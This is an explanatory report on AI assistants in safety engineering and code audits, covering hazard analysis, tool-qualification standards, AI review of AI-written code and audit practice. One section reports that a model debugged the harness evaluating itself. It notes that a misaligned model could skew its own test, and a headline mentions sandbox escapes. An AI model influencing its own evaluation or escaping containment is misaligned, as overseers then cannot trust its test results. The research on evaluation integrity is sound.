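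That last argument is strongest when the alternative is no analysis at all, so a small company without a safety engineer may gain from an imperfect list. An aircraft maker with an experienced team has more to lose from using one.

Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, is more open to these tools than Graydon and Lehman but shares some of their concerns. Working with John Rushby, Bloomfield had Gemini Pro translate 285 claims from real safety cases into a simple logical form and back. The meaning survived for about 87% of the claims and was changed or partly lost for the rest, as when "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" became "complexities". If errors were independent, an argument with 20 claims would have about a 6% chance (0.87²⁰) of every claim keeping its meaning.

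Bloomfield also asked ChatGPT and Gemini for defeaters to claims from a project on nuclear safety software, then estimated how many existed in total. The method comes from ecology, where researchers tag a sample of fish and see how many turn up in a second catch:

estimated total = defeaters on list 1 × defeaters on list 2 / defeaters on both

If two lists of 40 defeaters had 23 in common, the estimated total would be 40 × 40 / 23 ≈ 70, close to Bloomfield's own estimate. That would leave 13 that neither model had found. But the formula assumes that the lists are independent, and models trained on similar text tend to find the same defeaters. The larger overlap would lower the estimate, so fewer defeaters would seem to be missing. Bloomfield calls the result speculative.

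The models found the general class of problem that Bloomfield considered most important, but not the specific defeater. Bloomfield found the exchange useful for understanding the system, but warns that long, persuasive lists can distract people and replace their own thinking.

### When a tool's errors can reach the product

Safety standards already have rules for tools. An error in a compiler, which makes source code runnable, can put a fault into a product, and a faulty testing tool can fail to reveal one. If nothing else would catch such errors, engineers have to show that they can rely on the tool, a process called tool qualification. The main standards decide when this is necessary in different ways:

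| Field | Standard | What decides how much evidence a tool needs |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | DO-178C, with DO-330 | Whether the tool replaces or reduces a required activity without anyone verifying its output, and whether it could insert an error or only miss one |
| Cars | ISO 26262 | Whether a tool error could affect safety, and how likely the project is to prevent or detect that error |
| Industrial equipment | IEC 61508 | Whether the tool can't affect the program, could miss a fault in it, or produces part of it |

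Suppose an assistant writes the code for the water heater's cut-off switch. Under the approach used for cars, the assistant needs no qualification if later checks are very likely to catch its errors. Studies of coding suggest that reviewers often fail to notice when a protection is missing, but safety projects usually require much stricter testing than the projects in those studies.

These rules fit a hazard list less well. Siddique argues that they treat a tool's output as either correct or incorrect, but a list whose entries are all correct can still discourage the engineer from looking for other hazards. Siddique therefore wants standards to qualify the whole workflow, including who sees what and when.

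Qualifying the assistant itself is also difficult, because its answers vary and its maker may replace the model. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, applied STPA to an AI hazard-analysis tool they had built. They identified hazards such as unlogged requests to the model, results that come from different model versions without anyone noticing, and reports released with validation errors remaining. An altered system description could also steer the analysis. These are possibilities the method identified, not accidents that had happened.

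Guidance on AI tools is still new. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers the use of AI to design and develop safety functions, but as a technical report, it doesn't set requirements. A more detailed series, TS 22440, is in preparation, and ISO/IEC closed comments on the draft of its third part in April 2026. According to ELISA (2026), a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, the draft series has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. ELISA's June overview also lists an aviation standard, ED-324/ARP6983, planned for the end of 2026.

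Another approach is to base the amount of human review on what the code does. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) proposes this for banks. A person would approve both the plan and the release of code that decides on loans, while internal tools would need only automatic checks and monitoring. Kang estimates that this would preserve 84–97% of coding agents' speed, but the figure comes from calculations rather than a trial.

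### Code that tests and monitors AI

AI safety researchers use assistants in much the same ways. For *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), a model proposed ways each unsafe control action might lead to harm, and a second copy of the model grouped them. The researchers caution that using a model this way can skew which scenarios people consider, and they call the results candidates rather than a complete list.

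Assistants also work on the software that runs tests on AI models and records the results. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* reports that Anthropic disclosed using Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software for evaluating that same model. The disclosure is in the model's system card, which reports its safety tests, in a section on the integrity of evaluations under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledged the risk that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its makers didn't intend, could influence its own test. An ordinary coding mistake could also distort the results.

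Faulty tests have already produced wrong results in research on coding. For example, a BaxBench test marked one of Farinha's applications as failing because it rejected the password "pass1". Nothing suggests that an AI assistant wrote that test.

That mistake made good code look bad, which gives someone a reason to investigate. A mistake that makes a dangerous model look safe is easier to miss. Suppose researchers give a model 200 tasks to see how often it does something dangerous. Fifty tasks crash, and the harness records each crash as safe behaviour. The model acts dangerously in 30 of the 150 tasks that finish:

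reported rate = 30 / 200 = 15%

rate among finished tasks = 30 / 150 = 20%

The gap would be wider if the crashes mostly affected long tasks and dangerous behaviour were more common in long tasks. The harness would still run normally and produce a believable number, so checking that it runs would not reveal the mistake.

One remedy is to give the harness recorded examples of dangerous behaviour and check whether it reports them all. If a fault hides each example with 25% probability, ten examples have a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of exposing it. The examples should include crashes, long answers and unusual formats, because a fault that affects only those cases won't show up in ten simple ones. Engineers can test a monitor the same way before they rely on it.

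## Can an audit rely on AI to check AI-written code?

An AI review can add a lot to an audit, but one that finds no flaws is weak evidence that the code is secure. When researchers gave recent models code with real past flaws, the models missed 29% to 82% of the flaws. Yet models from 2026 have found serious flaws in software that experts had been reviewing for years.

According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, an Illinois law signed in July will require the largest AI developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. It is the first US state law to require such audits.

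### Shared blind spots

An audit is useful only if the checker can find what the code's writer missed. A model tends to write the code that is most common in its training data, even when that code lacks a needed protection. A similar model has probably learned from much the same data, so it may fail to flag the missing protection. Even *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that coding agents can replace human inspection, concedes that a model family's blind spots in writing and reviewing code may be correlated. It recommends using several agents, possibly based on different models.

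Suppose a program contains 100 flaws. A reviewer that catches 90% of them leaves 10. Now suppose that 40 of the flaws are of a kind the reviewer tends to overlook, such as missing protections, and that it catches only a tenth of those:

flaws left = 60 × 0.1 + 40 × 0.9 = 6 + 36 = 42

A second review helps much more if it doesn't have the same weakness:

| Second review | Ordinary flaws left | Overlooked kind left | Total left |
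|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 36 | 42 |
| Same reviewer again | 0.6 | 32.4 | 33 |
| Different reviewer that catches 60% of both kinds | 2.4 | 14.4 | 17 |

The different reviewer is much worse at finding ordinary flaws, but it leaves about half as many flaws undetected overall as the repeated review does. These invented numbers also make the repeated review look too effective, because they assume that the model is no more likely to miss a flaw it has already missed. In practice, the same model would probably miss some of the same flaws again.

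People have shared blind spots too. All 44 professionals in Mousavi and colleagues' experiment left out the same check of the server's name.

### Models that review their own mistakes

*Broken by Default* offers some evidence that models can recognise flaws in code they wrote themselves. The researchers took 89 programs in which they had mathematically proved a flaw, and asked the model that wrote each one to review it for vulnerabilities. The models recognised 70 of the 89 flaws (79%), and individual models ranged from 67% to 100%. But every program was flawed, so a reviewer that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%. Each model also reviewed only its own code, so the result doesn't show whether a different model would have done better.

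Some mistakes are harder for a model to detect. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) tested whether models could tell if programs still behaved the same after the models converted them from Python 2 to Python 3. In Python 2, dividing 7 by 2 gives 3, while in Python 3 it gives 3.5, so a program that keeps the division sign can silently produce different results. The models caught about 68% of the silent changes in their own work, though one model caught all of its own and another caught none. Several correctly explained the difference between the two Python versions but still reported that nothing had changed.

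Apparent authorship may also affect a model's judgement of code. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), ten models rated code changes as more correct and less risky when researchers presented the changes as the models' own.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared reviewers more directly, using 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 with 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by Opus 4.6 caught 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 caught 56.7% (p = 0.006). But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been a better reviewer.

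The model also hadn't made the errors itself, and two-thirds of the material was tutorials and presentation scripts. Song could not verify some of the records of the same-model reviews. A clean test would have equally capable models review both their own real mistakes and each other's. Nobody appears to have published such a test for security flaws.

A blind spot can also come from missing information. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI review on small functions with one planted bug each. Claude caught every textbook bug, such as a mistake in the leap-year rule. For bugs that took knowledge of a particular field to catch, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model family. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values. In one experiment, all five AI reviews of it criticized how the data was sorted but called the method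 correct.

### Detection and false alarms

The closest test to a real security audit comes from Airbnb. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, collected vulnerabilities that outside researchers, hired testers or the company's own engineers had found in its software. They gave three models either the change that introduced a flaw or the code as it was just before someone fixed it, without saying that anything was wrong. The models found these shares of the flaws:

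| Model | Reviewing the change (40 flaws) | Searching the existing code (49 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 61.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 36.7% |

These flaws had all got past the company's earlier checks, so they were probably harder to spot than average. But the models that searched existing code started from a fixed list of files, which made the search easier. GPT-5.5 judged which findings matched the known flaws, and may have been biased towards its own findings.

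An audit has reason to use more than one model, because each caught a flaw that the other missed or underrated. On three occasions, GPT-5.5 read a file that loaded data in a way well known to be dangerous, because it can let an attacker run code, and reported nothing. Sonnet 4.6 reliably identified that flaw. In another case, Sonnet described a missing permission check as merely unconventional, while GPT-5.5 identified that it let anyone act on behalf of any user.

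All three models consistently missed four kinds of flaw:

- mistakes in business rules and ways to exhaust the system's resources
- packages with known vulnerabilities
- responses that reveal fields meant only for internal use
- dangerous input that passes through several services before it does harm

Adding another similar model would therefore not have solved the problem. The study also didn't measure false alarms, because an unexpected finding might have been a real, unreported flaw.

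In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured both kinds of error on newer models, but for correctness instead of security. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 reviewed 90 AI-written changes to Django, a Python web framework. All had passed the original tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The reviewers accepted 45–78% of the wrong changes and rejected 6–20% of the correct ones, depending on the model and its effort setting.

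Suppose that 17 of 100 incoming changes are wrong, roughly the rate for Django changes that pass the original tests. Opus 5.5 at medium effort would accept about eight of the wrong changes and reject about five of the 83 correct ones. The share of wrong changes among those accepted would fall from 17% to about 9%, which is useful, but acceptance would still be a poor guarantee that a change is correct. The model may perform better than this, because 32 of the 55 wrong changes lacked behaviour that the original request may not have required.

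False alarms can be a larger problem in other settings. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often rejected correct code because they wrongly judged that it failed its requirements. A team that gets many false alarms may start to ignore the real ones.

Combining checkers can also fail if one relies on another. In Liu and Gao's *Trusting the Tool* (2026), models audited C and C++ functions with notes from a static analysis program. When a note falsely indicated that a missing check was present, the models' detection of real vulnerabilities was up to 19 percentage points lower than with true notes about the same code. False warnings never significantly lowered accuracy, and the models disputed them far more often than false reassurances. Verifying each note separately recovered 12 points for one model and fewer for another. If an auditor gives one tool's reassuring report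 to a second tool, the second tool's assessment may therefore not be independent.

### Serious flaws in long-reviewed software

The strongest evidence for using AI in audits comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 with companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic (2026) said at the launch that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major web browser and operating system. The many experts who had reviewed this software had missed these flaws.

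By May, six security firms and Anthropic had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated as high or critical. About 91% were valid, and 62% were as severe as the model had estimated. *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, by the developer of another AI system, describes how that system found a whole set of previously unknown flaws in OpenSSL, an encryption library used across the internet. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic's newer model is better still at finding vulnerabilities.

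The value of the findings is more disputed than their existence. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that projects had marked only 217 of 37,966 findings as fixed by early November. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it has an interest in how people judge such findings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) cites newer figures from Anthropic, which list 629 confirmed fixes among 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects. The two sources seem to count different things, but both show far more findings than fixes. Maintainers' lack of time may explain this gap as much as the quality of the reports does.

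The larger limitation for an audit is that these figures cover only the flaws the model reported. Even if 91% of those are real, the model could have missed most of the flaws in the code. People also presumably wrote most of this long-reviewed software, so Glasswing doesn't test whether models overlook mistakes that similar models tend to make.

Agreement among many AI reviewers can't replace a practical test either. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes how more than 80 agents, some of them assigned to find objections, unanimously agreed that OpenSSL had a vulnerability, but a single test that ran the software disproved this.

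### Why a model can find flaws that it also leaves in

*Broken by Default* shows that a model can recognise a flaw in code it has just written. One likely reason is that a request to build a feature leads the model to write code resembling ordinary programs, which often lack protections, while a request to find vulnerabilities leads it to write text resembling security reports, which focus on missing protections.

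Instructions may also affect how thoroughly a model reviews code. When Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri asked Opus 4.7 to review a change and avoid raising theoretical issues, in 12 of 40 cases it returned an empty report without opening any files. When they asked for a thorough search, it examined files about three times as often and found about twice the share of flaws. The flaws and prompts differed between the two tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions.

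A model writing code also has to get every risky decision right, while a model looking for flaws can fail many times before one attempt succeeds. Suppose a project has 200 such decisions and a model gets each one right 98% of the time. The chance that the project has no flaws is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%. If a model has only a 5% chance of finding a flaw on each attempt, its chance of finding one in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. It can also discard wrong guesses if it can test them.

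These explanations fit the evidence but are inferences. They suggest that a separate search for flaws is worthwhile even with the same model that wrote the code, as long as nobody treats the result as proof that the remaining code is safe.

### Human reviewers who see the AI's review first

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested whether people catch what an AI reviewer misses. They had 29 developers complete 72 reviews of small programs with planted problems. The developers started some reviews from one written by ChatGPT, using GPT-4, and did others without an AI review.

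The median reviewer found 50% of the planted problems, with or without a ChatGPT review. ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the problems on average, so the reviewers who received them added little. If reviewers had found half the problems on their own and then added ChatGPT's findings, they would have found about 71% (1 − 0.5 × 0.58), assuming the problems they missed were unrelated to the ones ChatGPT missed.

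Developers who started from ChatGPT's review mostly commented on the lines it had flagged, which helps explain the result. As a group, they covered 371 different lines, compared with 484 for developers without an AI review. Those who used the review did not save time or feel significantly more confident.

When the researchers secretly supplied a review that listed every planted problem, developers usually kept the whole list. The quality of the final review therefore depended heavily on that of the review they were given. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after people have finished their own.

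The experiment was too small to rule out a substantial effect in either direction. The estimated odds of finding a problem were almost the same with and without ChatGPT's review, but the 95% interval runs from about half the odds to about double. Most of the planted problems concerned maintainability, not security. Current models would write better reviews, which would raise the number of problems found but might also give people less reason to look elsewhere in the code.

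Labelling code as AI-written probably won't make reviewers check it more carefully. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), engineers looked longer at code with this label but did not review it more thoroughly. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), an experiment with 385 participants, found no clear effect from labelling a suggested change as AI-written or human-written. Participants accepted wrong suggestions more often when the code was complex, which is when an audit most needs careful review.

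### What an auditor should ask for

The evidence supports five requests, though researchers have tested some of them much more than others:

| Request | Status |
|---|---|
| A threat model written before the AI review | Inference |
| A record of which choices people delegated | Inference |
| Tests that run the system | Tested |
| Checkers of different origin | Partly tested |
| Known flaws planted to measure detection | Tested in research; inference for audits |

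A threat model describes what a system has to protect, who might attack it and how. For a login page, it might include an attacker who tries thousands of passwords, so the auditor would look for a limit on failed attempts. Writing the threat model before seeing the AI's findings should also keep those findings from limiting what the auditor checks.

The record of delegated choices should include the original requests to the assistant, any guidance files, and the libraries, services and settings that nobody specified. Those unspecified choices are a sensible place to start the audit because developers may not have considered the alternatives. For code completion, a full record may be impossible because accepted suggestions are not marked.

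Auditors should then test for the attacks in the threat model, for example by sending repeated wrong passwords or requesting another customer's invoice. In Ong and Vikati's 12 applications, such tests revealed missing login limits where scanners had reported nothing. A system that passes every test may still be insecure.

An audit could use checkers of different origin, such as a model from another company, a conventional analysis tool and a person. They should work separately so that a clean result from one doesn't influence the others. Using different checkers isn't enough if none of them can detect the relevant flaw. In *Broken by Default*, six conventional tools together flagged only two of 90 programs with proven flaws.

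The audit firm zkSecurity notes that it is easy to demonstrate that an AI auditing tool produces findings. To estimate what a tool misses, an auditor can plant known flaws in a copy of the program and count how many it finds:

estimated real flaws = real flaws found / share of planted flaws found

The planted flaws have to include the kinds the reviewer might overlook. In the earlier example, the reviewer found 58 real flaws and missed 42. If the auditor planted only ordinary flaws, the reviewer would find about 90% of them. The auditor would then estimate that there were 58 / 0.9 ≈ 64 real flaws and that only about six remained, instead of 42.

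Estimating each kind separately gives the correct totals of 60 ordinary flaws (54 / 0.9) and 40 of the overlooked kind (4 / 0.1). But this requires many planted flaws. If the reviewer finds one of ten planted flaws of the overlooked kind, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 40%, and the program could contain from 10 to about 200 such flaws. An organisation with good records can add real examples by running the reviewer on versions of its own software from just before the fix for a known vulnerability.
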